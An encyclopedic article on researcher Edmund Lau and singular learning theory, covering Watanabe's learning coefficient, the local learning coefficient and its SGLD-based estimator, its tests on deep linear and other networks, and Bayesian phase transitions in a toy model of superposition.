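# Edmund Lau: singular learning theory at the University of Melbourne and the local learning coefficient

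## Lau's path and the Melbourne group

Edmund Lau is a researcher in singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics that studies models, including neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Lau is known mainly as first author of *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient* (2023), written with Daniel Murfet and Susan Wei while Lau was a doctoral student at the University of Melbourne. The paper offered a practical way to estimate the local learning coefficient, a measure of how complex a trained network is. Researchers have since used it to look for distinct stages in the training of small language models.

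Public information about Lau as a person consists only of a student address on a paper, an entry in a supervisor's CV, a seminar notice and a few lists of collaborators, so an account of Lau mostly covers the work and the group around it.

### Watanabe's theory in outline

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting of its parameters, which are a list of numbers. In a neural network the parameters are the weights, and each setting of them gives a distribution over outputs for any input. The loss measures how badly a setting fits the data. In this literature it is usually the average negative log probability that the model assigns to the data. For a network that predicts a number with noise of fixed size, this is half the squared error plus a constant.

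Ordinary training adjusts the weights step by step to lower the loss, and ends with one network. A Bayesian statistician instead works with a probability distribution over all possible weights, starting with a prior chosen before any data arrive. After n data points, the statistician multiplies the prior at each choice of weights w by exp(−nL(w)), where L(w) is the average loss on those points, and rescales so that the total probability is one. The result is the posterior, which concentrates around weights with low loss as n grows.

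How the posterior gathers depends on the model. Textbook results assume that different parameters always give different distributions, and that the Fisher information matrix, which records how fast the distribution changes as the parameters move in each direction, is positive definite everywhere, so that no direction has zero effect. A model that meets both conditions is regular, and its posterior narrows into a Gaussian bump around the single best parameter. Any other model is singular. Neural networks fail the conditions. For example, if a unit outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's function unchanged.

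In an interview with Filan (2024) on the AI safety podcast AXRP, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet said that this failure would be a technicality if it were the only one. He finds the subject interesting because different kinds of solution have different kinds of degeneracy, meaning different amounts and patterns of freedom to move the parameters without changing the loss. Bayesian learning then trades accuracy against degeneracy.

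The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe found the number that governs this tradeoff, the learning coefficient λ. Suppose V(t) is the volume of parameters whose expected loss is within t of the minimum. As t approaches zero, V(t) shrinks like t^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. When λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly, so plenty of parameters are still within t of the minimum even when t is small.

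For a regular model with d parameters, λ = d/2. *Introduction to Singular Learning Theory* gives one version of the derivation. These notes are undated and name no author, but they are on a personal site whose address matches Lau's name and initials. Near the single best parameter, in suitable coordinates, the excess loss is a sum of d squares, so the parameters with excess loss below t fill a d-dimensional ball of radius √t. The volume of this ball is proportional to (√t)^d = t^(d/2).

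Degeneracy lowers the learning coefficient λ. Murfet gave Filan the example of a model with ten parameters whose loss near its minimum is a sum of only eight squares. Two directions are free, so λ is 4, where a regular model would have 5. Counting free directions is not enough in general, though. With one parameter, an excess loss of w⁴ has a single minimum and no free direction, just like the w² of a regular model. But when t falls a hundredfold, the interval of values of w with excess loss below t shrinks tenfold for w² and only about threefold for w⁴, so λ is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴.

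Two of Watanabe's theorems show why λ matters to statisticians. The first concerns the free energy, a score for a whole model (lower is better) defined as the negative logarithm of the total posterior weight before rescaling. For large n it is approximately nL(w₀) + λ log n, where w₀ is a best parameter. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between models, has d/2 in place of λ. The second theorem concerns prediction. If one averages the predictions of all parameters, weighted by the posterior, the expected error beyond the unavoidable part falls off like λ/n. This result applies to the Bayesian average, and Murfet acknowledged to Filan that nobody has fully connected it to the test error of a single network trained in the ordinary way.

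In these theorems, λ is defined for a whole model and the true distribution being learned. Measuring the same volume around each best parameter separately gives a value for each one, and λ is the smallest of these values. Lau's work is about the separate values.

### How the theory reached deep learning at Melbourne

Murfet trained as an algebraic geometer and spent years on derived categories, the mathematics of string theory and then linear logic. In the interview, Murfet traced an interest in deep learning to friends and colleagues at UCLA around 2012 to 2014, and credited two later events with the decision to take it seriously as science: AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, and an early paper by Hestness and colleagues showing that the performance of networks improves predictably with scale. Looking for a way to apply geometry to deep learning, Murfet opened Watanabe's book *Algebraic Geometry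 and Statistical Learning Theory*, decided that "this is some kind of crazy theory", and put it away, but later came back to it. Murfet's background suits the theory because the general method for computing λ is resolution of singularities. This theorem of algebraic geometry supplies coordinates in which the excess loss becomes a plain product of powers, and the exponents give λ.

Wei's background is in statistics. According to Wei's CV, Wei studied mathematics at Berkeley, completed a doctorate in statistics at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill in 2014, and then held a postdoctoral post in Lausanne and an assistant professorship in biostatistics at Minnesota. Wei joined Melbourne's School of Mathematics and Statistics in 2018.

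In October 2020, Murfet and Wei, with Mingming Gong, Hui Li, Jesse Gell-Redman and Thomas Quella, set out the case for the theory in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*. They called the paper an invitation, and much of it explains Watanabe's results to people who work on neural networks. Lau was not an author, and the 2022 journal version lists Wei first. Their main objection is to counting parameters. Under the usual information criterion, one should almost never choose a large network, because the penalty grows with the number of parameters, d. But the criterion relies on the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian and is invalid for a singular model. If the learning coefficient λ replaces d/2, the penalty may be far smaller, which would fit with how well large networks do in practice.

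In the paper, Murfet and colleagues also argued against the popular idea that networks generalise because they reach "flat" minima, where the loss has little curvature around the trained weights. In a singular model some directions have no curvature at all, and they argued that the number of directions in which the model actually changes matters more than how steeply the loss rises along them.

Their experiments were small. In one, they trained networks with three inputs and three outputs, froze the early layers at their trained values, and sampled the posterior over the last one or two layers, which had at most 18 weights. Averaging predictions over the samples beat the single most probable network in all four designs they tabulated. In one design, averaging reduced the fitted slope of error against 1/n from 5.3 to about 3.1. The Laplace approximation performed very badly, with slopes above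 1,000. Singularity cannot be the only reason, because the approximation did this badly even on the last layer alone, where they had expected it to be sound. They were also surprised that sampling one layer often did better than sampling two, and suggested that the sampler may work poorly in singular models.

The other experiment tested whether λ rises as the truth gets more complicated, which cannot happen in a regular model. The model was a two-layer network with five hidden units and 21 parameters, and the data came from networks of the same shape with three, four or five active units. The estimates of λ were 0.526, 0.540 and 0.555. They rise as predicted, but the steps are smaller than most of the reported standard deviations (around 0.025), so the support is weak. It is more striking how low the estimates are. A regular model of this size would have λ = 10.5, and if the loss near its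 minimum in the five-unit case were a sum of squares in the directions that affect it, λ would be 8. Murfet and colleagues concluded that the loss has a more degenerate shape, but they had no theoretical value for these networks to check against, and poor estimation could also produce such low values.

The paper ends with a list of open problems, including how to estimate λ for large networks. No procedure was known for modern networks, and the best sampling methods did not scale. The authors thought the theory could be useful without exact values, but a measure of complexity that nobody could compute for a real network would not get much use outside mathematics.

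### The turn to AI alignment

The group's link with AI safety began when Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, then a doctoral student in London, asked Murfet whether singular learning theory had anything to offer alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Murfet first said no, because the parts of the alignment literature that a mathematician could readily follow seemed far from statistics. Murfet was already convinced that AI capabilities would keep growing, reconsidered after reading more, and had sketched a research programme by the middle of 2023.

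The idea of developmental interpretability came from Watanabe's free energy formula. When there are few data, a simple but less accurate solution can have most of the posterior probability. As data accumulate, that probability can shift rather suddenly to a more complex and more accurate solution, because the formula multiplies error by the number of data points, n, and complexity only by log n. Murfet proposed that networks in training might also acquire their internal structure in stages, and that researchers could study these stages somewhat as biologists study the development of an embryo. Extending this from the Bayesian posterior to ordinary training is a conjecture, as Murfet told Filan, and researchers have to test it case by case.

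A conference in Berkeley in June and July 2023 brought singular learning theory to alignment researchers. That October, van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Announcing Timaeus*, introduced a research group devoted to the theory and to developmental interpretability, with a first grant of $142,000 and Murfet as research director. They also stated the best objection to the programme, that nobody yet knew how common phase transitions are in the training of networks, or whether these transitions make a good target for alignment work.

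Interest also spread back to the statistical side. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024), a survey of the mathematics, includes a subsection on alignment. According to that subsection, the parameters of a singular model have no uniquely determined role, so a designer cannot tell by inspecting them whether the model has learned what was intended.

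### Lau's doctoral years

Wei's CV, the fullest record of Lau's position, lists "Edmund Tiew Hong Lau" as a doctoral student at Melbourne from "2020 to present", with Murfet as co-supervisor. The CV is undated but includes talks from December 2024, which suggests Lau had been a student for at least four years.

Murfet recalls that Lau helped with the group's main open problem, finding the learning coefficient λ for a model. Before Lau's work, this more or less meant assigning a doctoral student to compute it by hand with hard algebraic geometry. Numerical estimates seemed to need accurate samples from the posterior, which are out of reach for a large network, and Murfet was "extremely pessimistic". Wei and Lau decided to try stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics anyway. This sampling method, which takes noisy gradient steps on small batches of data, needs little compute, but few people would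 trust it to map a complicated posterior. It worked well enough to be useful, perhaps because the learning coefficient depends on coarse features of the posterior that even a crude sampler can capture.

The resulting paper came out in August 2023 and lists Lau's student address at Melbourne on its first page. In May 2024, Murfet recalled writing it "a couple of years ago", so the work may date back to 2022.

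Lau was the second author of an October 2023 paper on phase transitions in a toy model of superposition, a small network that stores more features than it has dimensions. The first author was Zhongtian Chen, another Melbourne doctoral student, and the others were Wei, Murfet and Jake Mendel, then an independent AI safety researcher. Lau and Liam Carroll wrote a post explaining the results, "Growth and Form in a Toy Model of Superposition", according to *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*, a web page that collects writing and talks on the subject.

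Timaeus launched that same month. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Van Wingerden and colleagues listed the August paper first among the outputs to which they had contributed, and included Lau, described as a Melbourne doctoral student, in a list of "friends and collaborators". The version that Timaeus posted on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, omits Lau and the other Melbourne doctoral students from that list, and describes Murfet as the founder of the research agenda, not as a member of the core team. The difference is unexplained, and neither version lists Lau as an employee.

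Zach Furman and George Wang joined for the larger experiments. Furman and Lau tested the estimator on networks of up to a hundred million parameters, and Wang, whom Timaeus had hired as a research assistant, also became a co-author. Wei spoke about this work in Paris in June 2024, and the abstract in CEREMADE's *Séminaire exceptionnel (Susan WEI, jeudi 13 juin)* (2024) describes it as joint work with "my PhD students Edmund Lau and Zach Furman" and with Murfet. Wei's CV does not list Furman among the doctoral students, so Furman's status is less certain than the abstract suggests.

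Lau and Wei also published a paper on their own in 2024, "Variational Bayesian neural networks via resolution of singularities", in the *Journal of Computational and Graphical Statistics*. Variational methods approximate an intractable posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions, and Wei had been giving talks on a version adapted to singular models since 2021. Alignment researchers cite this paper less than any of Lau's other work, but it shows that Lau's doctoral research went beyond the learning coefficient.

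Lau, Furman and colleagues presented the estimator in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2025) at AISTATS, a peer-reviewed conference on artificial intelligence and statistics. Wei's page for the paper describes the earlier preprint as a slightly different formulation with more emphasis on the mathematics.

It is unclear whether or when Lau completed the doctorate. Web searches turn up no thesis, but this is weak evidence because search engines can miss theses held in university repositories. No public record of Lau's earlier degrees could be found, nor any account by Lau of how they came to the subject.

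### After Melbourne

Both supervisors left the university within a few months of each other. Wei's homepage lists a move to Monash University, also in Melbourne, in December 2024. Murfet left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, according to the MATS profile *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, and in 2026 co-founded Resolution, an organisation working on the alignment of superintelligent AI. Resolution first launched as Sequent, according to a note in the announcement on Murfet's Alignment Forum page. The announcement does not list Lau as a founder, and no source identifies Lau as staff at Resolution or Timaeus.

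The one sign of Lau's own direction is a 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government research body. The post, *Research Areas in Learning Theory*, appeared under Lau's account on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical writing about AI alignment. It belongs to a series describing work that UK AISI hoped to support through the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million. UK AISI hosts the same research area on the project's website, where the text cites Lau's work on the local learning coefficient.

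No public source found so far confirms that AISI employed Lau, or in what role. Lau may well have taken a job there, since organisations do not usually publish funding priorities through a stranger's account. But the account that posted them has no biography and lists no employer, and an outside adviser or temporary contributor could have posted the same text.

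## The local learning coefficient and its estimator

Watanabe's learning coefficient λ describes a whole model, but training ends at one set of weights. Those weights may not be the most degenerate or have the lowest possible loss. A global estimate would also require samples from around every good set of weights, which is infeasible for a large network. Lau and colleagues therefore restricted the definition to the neighbourhood of a single parameter w*, such as the weights of a trained network.

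### Definition and small examples

Let w* be a local minimum of the expected loss. Choose a neighbourhood of w* small enough that no parameter in it has a lower loss, and that no equally good parameter in it is more degenerate. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameters in the neighbourhood whose loss exceeds the loss at w* by less than ε. As ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC) at w*, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. When m = 1 the logarithm drops out.

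The one-parameter losses w² and w⁴ still have values of 1/2 and 1/4 under this definition. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) describe the exponent λ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify a good enough parameter each time the permitted error is halved.

Now suppose there are two parameters, x and y, and the excess loss is x² + y⁴. The region where the excess loss is below ε is roughly √ε across in one direction and ε^(1/4) in the other, so its area shrinks like ε^(3/4) and λ = 3/4. A common shortcut estimates λ as half the rank of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the loss curves. Here it is 1, because y⁴ has no curvature at zero, so the shortcut gives 1/2. No direction leaves the loss exactly constant, so counting such directions would wrongly suggest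 the regular value of 1.

The logarithm appears when sets of good parameters cross. For example, an excess loss of x²y² is zero along both axes, and the area where the loss is below ε shrinks like √ε · log(1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

Lau and colleagues use a more surprising example, with excess loss (x − 1)²(x² + y²)⁴. This loss is zero along the line x = 1 and at the origin. Near the line, it curves in only one direction, so λ = 1/2. Near the origin, it grows like the eighth power of the distance, so the area where the loss is below ε shrinks like ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. The isolated point is more degenerate than the line, even though the loss stays at zero along the line and rises in every direction from the point. With enough data, the posterior concentrates near the origin.

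That conclusion depends on both places having the same loss. If the losses differ, the free energy is eventually lower at the better fit, whatever the values of λ. The LLC alone also doesn't determine test error, because the λ/n term in Watanabe's prediction theorem is added to L(w*), which can easily be larger.

The LLC also measures complexity relative to a particular model, and it can disagree with ordinary ideas of what is simple. Furman and Lau constructed a model with a single parameter w that gives weight w⁸ to the identity function and 1 − w⁸ to a random lookup table. The identity function has λ = 1/2 and the lookup table has λ = 1/16, so the table is far simpler by this measure. They consider the example contrived because the weights of a real network define its algorithm instead of blending two existing ones, and they leave open whether the LLC depends less on the model for neural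 networks.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a space with millions of dimensions, so Lau and colleagues adapted Watanabe's 2013 method for estimating λ from the average loss of random samples. The procedure has four steps.

1. Start at the trained weights w* and record their average loss L(w*) on the n training examples.
2. Define a probability distribution over weights proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). The quadratic penalty, of strength γ, holds the samples near w*. The inverse temperature β is 1/log n, which flattens the posterior so that samples climb further up the sides of the basin.
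3. Sample from this distribution with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step adds a pull back towards w*, a push down the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data, and Gaussian noise.
4. Average the loss over the samples and compute λ̂ = nβ × (mean sampled loss − L(w*)).

Suppose a network is trained on 60,000 examples, and the mean loss of the sampled weights is 0.02 above the loss at w*. The natural logarithm of 60,000 is about 11.0, so nβ is about 5,454 and λ̂ is about 109.

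If the volume of weights with excess loss below ε grows like ε^λ, then, ignoring the penalty, the samples' excess losses have density proportional to ε^(λ−1) · exp(−nβε). This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the mean by nβ gives λ. Watanabe proved rigorously that the estimate becomes unbiased as n grows, but his theorem assumes exact samples from a bounded neighbourhood. SGLD gives approximate samples, and the penalty discourages distant weights without excluding them, as Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge about their own use of it in *From Global to Local* (2025).

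### The 2023 tests

In the first version of the paper, Lau and colleagues mainly wanted the estimates to rank parameters correctly, with more degenerate parameters receiving lower estimates. They began with two-parameter models whose λ is known. The output was the input multiplied by powers of the two parameters, plus noise, and the true parameters were both zero. They drew 1,000 data points, repeated each experiment ten times, and compared SGLD with a slower and more careful Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) sampler.

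| Product of parameters | True λ | SGLD mean (standard deviation) | Careful MCMC mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁w₂³ | 0.17 | 0.11 (0.07) | 0.12 (0.04) |
| w₁w₂² | 0.25 | 0.14 (0.12) | 0.19 (0.11) |
| w₁w₂ | 0.50 | 0.32 (0.14) | 0.33 (0.15) |
| w₂ | 0.50 | 0.45 (0.11) | 0.41 (0.12) |

The averages are all too low, but they mostly rise with the true value. The careful sampler's averages are low as well, so SGLD is not the main cause. For w₁w₂, where m = 2, much of the gap probably comes from the logarithmic factor, which the estimator ignores. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, notes that for a loss of this shape, the quantity measurable at a finite temperature is below 1/2.

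They also ran 500 tests on the example with the line and the isolated point. The estimates clustered around the correct values of 1/2 and 1/4, with considerable spread.

The largest test used a network with about 1.9 million weights that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. No true value exists for comparison, so Lau and colleagues trained the network 80 times with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and 80 times with entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to find degenerate regions. As they predicted, the entropy-SGD networks had lower estimates. Both sets of estimates were on the order of 1,000, whereas a regular model with as many parameters would have a λ of about 930,000.

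The comparison between optimisers is better evidence than the figure of 1,000. It held up across a range of settings, but the estimates kept rising as the sampling chains got longer, and the main runs used only 400 steps. Those runs also used γ = 100, while the recommended range in the later version of the paper is 1 to 10. Both choices tend to lower the estimate.

### Deep linear networks with known values

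The 2023 tests did not show whether the estimator measured λ in a large network or only something correlated with it. Furman and Lau could address this because the mathematician Miki Aoyagi had just published a formula for the learning coefficient of deep linear networks. Such a network multiplies its input by a series of matrices, with no nonlinear steps between them. A single matrix could compute the same function, but many combinations of matrices have the same product, so the network's loss landscape is highly degenerate.

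They generated random networks in six size classes, from about a thousand parameters to about a hundred million. Networks in the largest class had 2 to 40 layers, each 500 to 3,000 units wide. To vary the degeneracy, they gave each matrix an even chance of being reduced to a random lower rank. They then ran SGLD from the true weights, for 10,000 steps in the two smallest classes and 50,000 in the others, and kept only the last tenth of each chain. The results include roughly a hundred experiments per class, except for the largest, which had 54. The estimates closely matched the theoretical values in every class. They also did so when SGLD started from a network trained by SGD, which is closer to how researchers use the method.

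Some sampling chains diverged numerically and gave no estimate, so the results cover only the runs that worked. Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest λ among all the best parameters, while the experiments measured the LLC at one best parameter chosen at random, so the formula gives only a lower bound on the LLC at that parameter. Furman and Lau expected the two values to be close but said that they did not know this for certain.

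Their other two experiments used small ReLU networks, whose weights one can rescale without changing the network's function. In one, they compared SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which computes gradients on all the data and rejects some steps to correct numerical errors. The two methods agreed almost exactly for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, and SGLD was much faster on the larger ones. This is good evidence that small batches do little harm, at least in a network with two hidden layers of twenty units. The comparison cannot show that either estimate is right, because both methods use the same formula and the true value is unknown.

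In the other experiment, they rescaled two adjacent layers in this harmless way, which changes many older measures of flatness. The estimated LLC stayed the same as the scaling constant varied over eight orders of magnitude. But they had adjusted the sampler's step size in each layer by hand, using that constant. So the estimate can stay unchanged under rescaling when the step sizes are set to match, but ordinary SGLD would have needed impractically small steps.

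### The AISTATS version

In the version they presented at AISTATS in 2025, Lau and colleagues brought the two lines of work together. They added the experiments on deep linear networks, an image model and a language model, and moved the MNIST comparison to an appendix. They also made a bolder claim, presenting the LLC as a complexity measure for deep networks in general, whereas the 2023 paper was about ranking parameters by degeneracy. The original algorithm averaged over the whole chain, but the revised advice is to discard everything before the loss levels off.

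Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They varied the learning rate, batch size, momentum and strength of a penalty on large weights, one at a time, with five random seeds for each setting. They estimated the LLC at regular points in training, keeping the sampler settings fixed within each set of experiments so that the estimates would be comparable. The experiments took about 287 hours of GPU time. They conclude that the LLC gives useful insight into how such training choices may influence a network's effective complexity.

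Fixed sampler settings make the comparison consistent but may also distort it, because settings that suit one network may suit another badly. The authors removed some runs by hand because they gave negative or divergent estimates. They describe these cases as rare and say that leaving them out widened the error bars without changing the curves.

In a more modest test on language models, they trained a two-layer transformer with about 3.4 million parameters ten times, on roughly five billion tokens each time, and estimated the LLC at the end of each run. The estimates were a small fraction of the parameter count and varied little between runs. The stated purpose was only to check that the estimate is consistent, and the test can't establish more than that, because a badly tuned sampler could be wrong by the same amount every time. They also set the inverse temperature to 1/log 100, although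 the dataset had far more than 100 examples, which is another reason not to treat the estimates as absolute values.

### Sampler settings and negative estimates

In the experience of Lau and colleagues, the step size matters most. Steps that are too small don't take the sampler far enough from w*, so the estimate is too low, while steps that are too large cause numerical errors that inflate the estimate or make it overflow. Larger networks generally need smaller steps and therefore longer chains. To choose the step size, they compute how often MALA would have accepted the sampler's moves and adjust it until the average acceptance rate is between 0.90 and 0.95. (The paper recommends increasing the step size when acceptance is too low, but this seems to be a slip for decreasing it, since smaller steps reduce the error.) They also recommend running the chain until the loss is flat, because even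 a slow upward drift can mean a serious underestimate.

The penalty strength γ is harder to choose. A direction in which the loss has curvature h should contribute 1/2 to λ, but the penalty reduces its contribution to ½ · nβh/(nβh + γ). In the MNIST experiment, where n was 60,000 and γ was 100, a direction with curvature 0.018 would therefore contribute about 1/4. Weakly curved directions disappear from the estimate as γ grows. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), changing only the sampler's settings on one trained model produced a log-linear relationship between γ and the estimated LLC. The paper recommends keeping the settings constant when comparing estimates and being wary of comparing any estimate with a theoretical value.

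Estimates of λ are sometimes negative, although the true value never is. This happens when the weights the sampler visits have a lower average loss than w*. Shorter chains, smaller steps or a stronger penalty can prevent this, but each also makes the sampler explore less. Lau and colleagues suggest keeping γ small and gradually lowering the step size while lengthening the chain.

Tuning will not solve the problem if w* is not a minimum, and weights taken from the middle of training usually are not minima. Cai works out the case where the loss is linear with gradient g, so there is no basin to measure. The sampler moves downhill, and the formula returns −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ. With nβ = 5,454 and γ = 100, a gradient of length 0.01 is enough to give an estimate of about −30.

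Furman and Lau had worked around this in an experiment on deep linear networks during training. They replaced the correct outputs in the data with the network's own current outputs, which made the current weights a global minimum. However, the estimate then describes the function the network currently computes rather than the task it is learning.

Cai uses the variance of the sampled losses instead of their mean. The gamma distribution above has variance λ/(nβ)², so multiplying it by (nβ)² also gives λ, without needing the loss at w*. Imai proposed this estimator in 2019. Noise from small batches tends to cancel in a mean but adds to a variance, so Cai evaluates the loss several times at each sampled point and subtracts the noise. In five networks trained on MNIST, that noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance at one point in training. The slope still affects the estimate, this time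 by adding a positive term, (nβ)²‖g‖²/γ. Cai therefore treats the result in the middle of training as a diagnostic that depends on the penalty, and calls it an LLC only under further conditions.

### Better samplers and theoretical bounds

Hitchcock and Hoogland examined the sampler, SGLD. Existing proofs that it converges assume that the gradient of the loss does not grow too fast far from the minimum. A deep linear network with N layers breaks this assumption whenever N is greater than one, because its loss is a polynomial of degree 2N. Related results show that the basic algorithm, run with full gradients, diverges under such conditions. So no theory yet explains why local sampling works. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) adds that the SGLD estimator is probably biased even with unlimited samples, by an amount that depends on the step size,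 and lists the size of the bias as an open problem.

Without a proof, Hitchcock and Hoogland built a stricter test. They used newer results on the geometry of deep linear networks to generate weights whose exact LLC they could compute, which removes the lower-bound problem in the earlier experiments. They tested five samplers on the most degenerate weights in networks of up to about a hundred million parameters, and on more typical weights in networks of up to about ten thousand.

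Plain SGLD gave accurate estimates at the typical weights but consistently low ones at the most degenerate weights. In the large networks, the step sizes that brought its average error close to zero also made a significant share of its runs diverge. RMSProp-SGLD, which adapts the step size to each parameter, was accurate over a wider range of settings, though it overestimated at the typical weights. It was also better at ranking networks correctly, which is what most applications need. In tests on parts of a small language model, badly tuned RMSProp-SGLD failed obviously, while plain SGLD could return a plausible wrong number with no warning.

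These results support the general approach of Lau and colleagues but weaken the case for the sampler they chose. Even the stricter test has a gap. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that in deep linear networks, λ is always half the local codimension, which is roughly the number of directions that lead away from the set of best parameters. In general, half the codimension is only an upper bound on λ, as the w⁴ example shows. Deep linear networks are the only family of large networks for which λ is known, so only the two-parameter models test the estimator on cases where λ falls below that bound.

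Furman and Lau said that checking the estimator's accuracy on nonlinear networks would have to wait for substantial new mathematics. Some of that mathematics now exists for shallow networks. In *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, Kurumadani (2026) derives an upper bound on the coefficient for networks with one hidden layer and describes it as a shopping problem. In the simplest case, the true function is zero, so every hidden unit is redundant. The budget is then the number of weights going into the hidden units, and the number of weights coming out is the limit on how many items one can buy. The prices are the powers that appear in the Taylor series of the activation function. One buys the cheapest items first, fractions allowed, and the bound is half the number of items bought.

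For a network with three tanh hidden units, one input and one output, Kurumadani's bound on λ is found by filling a capacity of 3 with items of size 1, 3, 5 and so on, one of each size. The first item takes up 1, and the remaining 2 fits two-thirds of the second, for a total of 5/3 items. The bound is half that total, 5/6, whereas a regular model with six parameters would have λ = 3. The bound agrees with the known exact values when there is one input, but it can be too high when there are two or more.

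An upper bound of this kind can show that an estimate is too large. It is less useful for catching the error that Hitchcock and Hoogland found in plain SGLD, which gave estimates that were too small at the most degenerate weights.

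## Phase transitions and compression in small and large networks

Lau and several co-authors used the local learning coefficient (LLC) to study whether a network moves through distinct solutions during training, and whether each new solution is more complex than the last. Their reasoning starts from the free energy of a phase.

### Why more data can favour a more complex solution

A phase is a region of parameter space around one kind of solution. Watanabe's free energy formula also applies to each phase separately, and the phase with the lowest free energy has the most posterior probability. If the best parameter in the region has loss L and LLC λ, the free energy for large n is approximately

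nL + λ log n + c,

where c collects terms that barely change with n, including the effect of the prior. As n grows, accuracy counts for more relative to complexity.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 2, a more accurate one has a loss of 0.08 and λ = 5, and c is the same for both. With 500 data points, their free energies are 62.4 and 71.1, so the simple solution has nearly 6,000 times as much posterior probability. The free energies are equal at about n = 1,040. With 2,000 data points, they are 215.2 and 198.0, so the more accurate solution is about 30 million times as probable. Most of the shift in probability happens between roughly 910 and 1,180 data points, where the odds go from ten to one for the simple solution to ten to one against it.

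The formula holds in the limit of large n, but a transition happens at a particular n, which may be too small for the approximation to be accurate. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested the formula on a network small enough to analyse by hand.

### A network whose solutions are polygons

The network comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Elhage and colleagues studied how networks store more features than they have dimensions. This works when few features are active at once, but the features interfere with one another.

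In the main version Chen and colleagues studied, the network compresses six inputs into two hidden dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them. Its output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W is a matrix with two rows and six columns, and b is a list of six biases, for a total of 18 parameters. Each data point has one active input, picked at random, with a value between 0 and 1.

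Each column of W belongs to one input and can be drawn as an arrow in the plane. When only input i is active, with value x, output j is (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)x + bⱼ, or zero if that is negative. Ideally output i equals x and the others are zero. Four arrows at right angles achieve this for four inputs. A fifth arrow must make an angle of less than 90 degrees with some other arrow, so the two inputs interfere. Negative biases reduce the error by keeping an output at zero until the interference is large enough to overcome them.

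Because only one input is active at a time, Chen and colleagues could integrate the squared error exactly. The loss is a sum of simple terms divided by 18. For example, if two arrows have a positive dot product a, and the bias b of the affected output is between −a and 0, the interference adds (a + b)³/a to the sum. An input the network ignores adds 1. A square that encodes four inputs perfectly and ignores two therefore has a loss of 2/18, or about 0.111.

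They used this formula to look for critical points, where the gradient is zero and training slows down or stops. They proved that squares, pentagons and hexagons of arrows are critical points, with zero-length arrows for any inputs left over. Other variants have different biases. In some, the network always outputs 1/12, the average value, for an ignored input. In others, a corner of a square has such a negative bias that its output never switches on. They catalogued 18 families for networks with six inputs, but do not claim to have found every critical point.

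For three of these families they could calculate the LLC exactly and compare it with estimates from SGLD.

| Solution | Loss | Exact LLC | Estimated LLC (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.0687 | 7 | 7.7 (0.9) |
| Pentagon, guessing the average for the sixth input | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 9.9 (1.3) |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 9.0 (0.6) |

In both cases, the exact value of λ is half the number of independent directions in which a small movement raises the loss. Rotating the hexagon leaves the loss unchanged, but any other small movement raises it, so 17 of the 18 directions count and λ = 17/2. In the plain pentagon, the sixth bias and the two coordinates of the sixth arrow can also change without affecting the loss, which leaves 14 directions and λ = 7.

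The estimates are close but somewhat high, and two are above 9, the largest value possible with 18 parameters. Chen and colleagues had to choose the sampler's step size by hand for each group of solutions, and they discarded chains that had more than 5% of their samples below the starting loss. Squares are harder still because the second derivatives of the loss are discontinuous there. With six inputs, nobody had exact LLC values, so the analysis of squares relies on estimates.

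### The posterior moves from pentagon to hexagon

The pentagon is simpler but the hexagon is more accurate, so the formula predicts a transition between them as n grows. Chen and colleagues took c from the prior, a standard normal distribution that penalises large weights. This makes c about 3.6 for the pentagon and 6.4 for the hexagon, and puts the transition at n = 601. Without c, the same calculation gives about 445, so the constant matters, though little is known theoretically about what else it should include.

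To check the prediction, they sampled the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, using ten random datasets at each size. They sorted the samples by the number of corners in the outline of the arrows and the number of positive biases. The hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 data points. With five inputs, both theory and sampling showed a transition from square to pentagon. With four inputs, the square has zero loss and, as expected, was dominant at every dataset size.

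This is good evidence that the free energy formula can work at moderate n, but only within a limited range. Below about 400 data points, many samples were far from any known polygon, so sorting them became unreliable. At 4,000 data points, the sampler failed because its chains got stuck in whichever phase they entered first.

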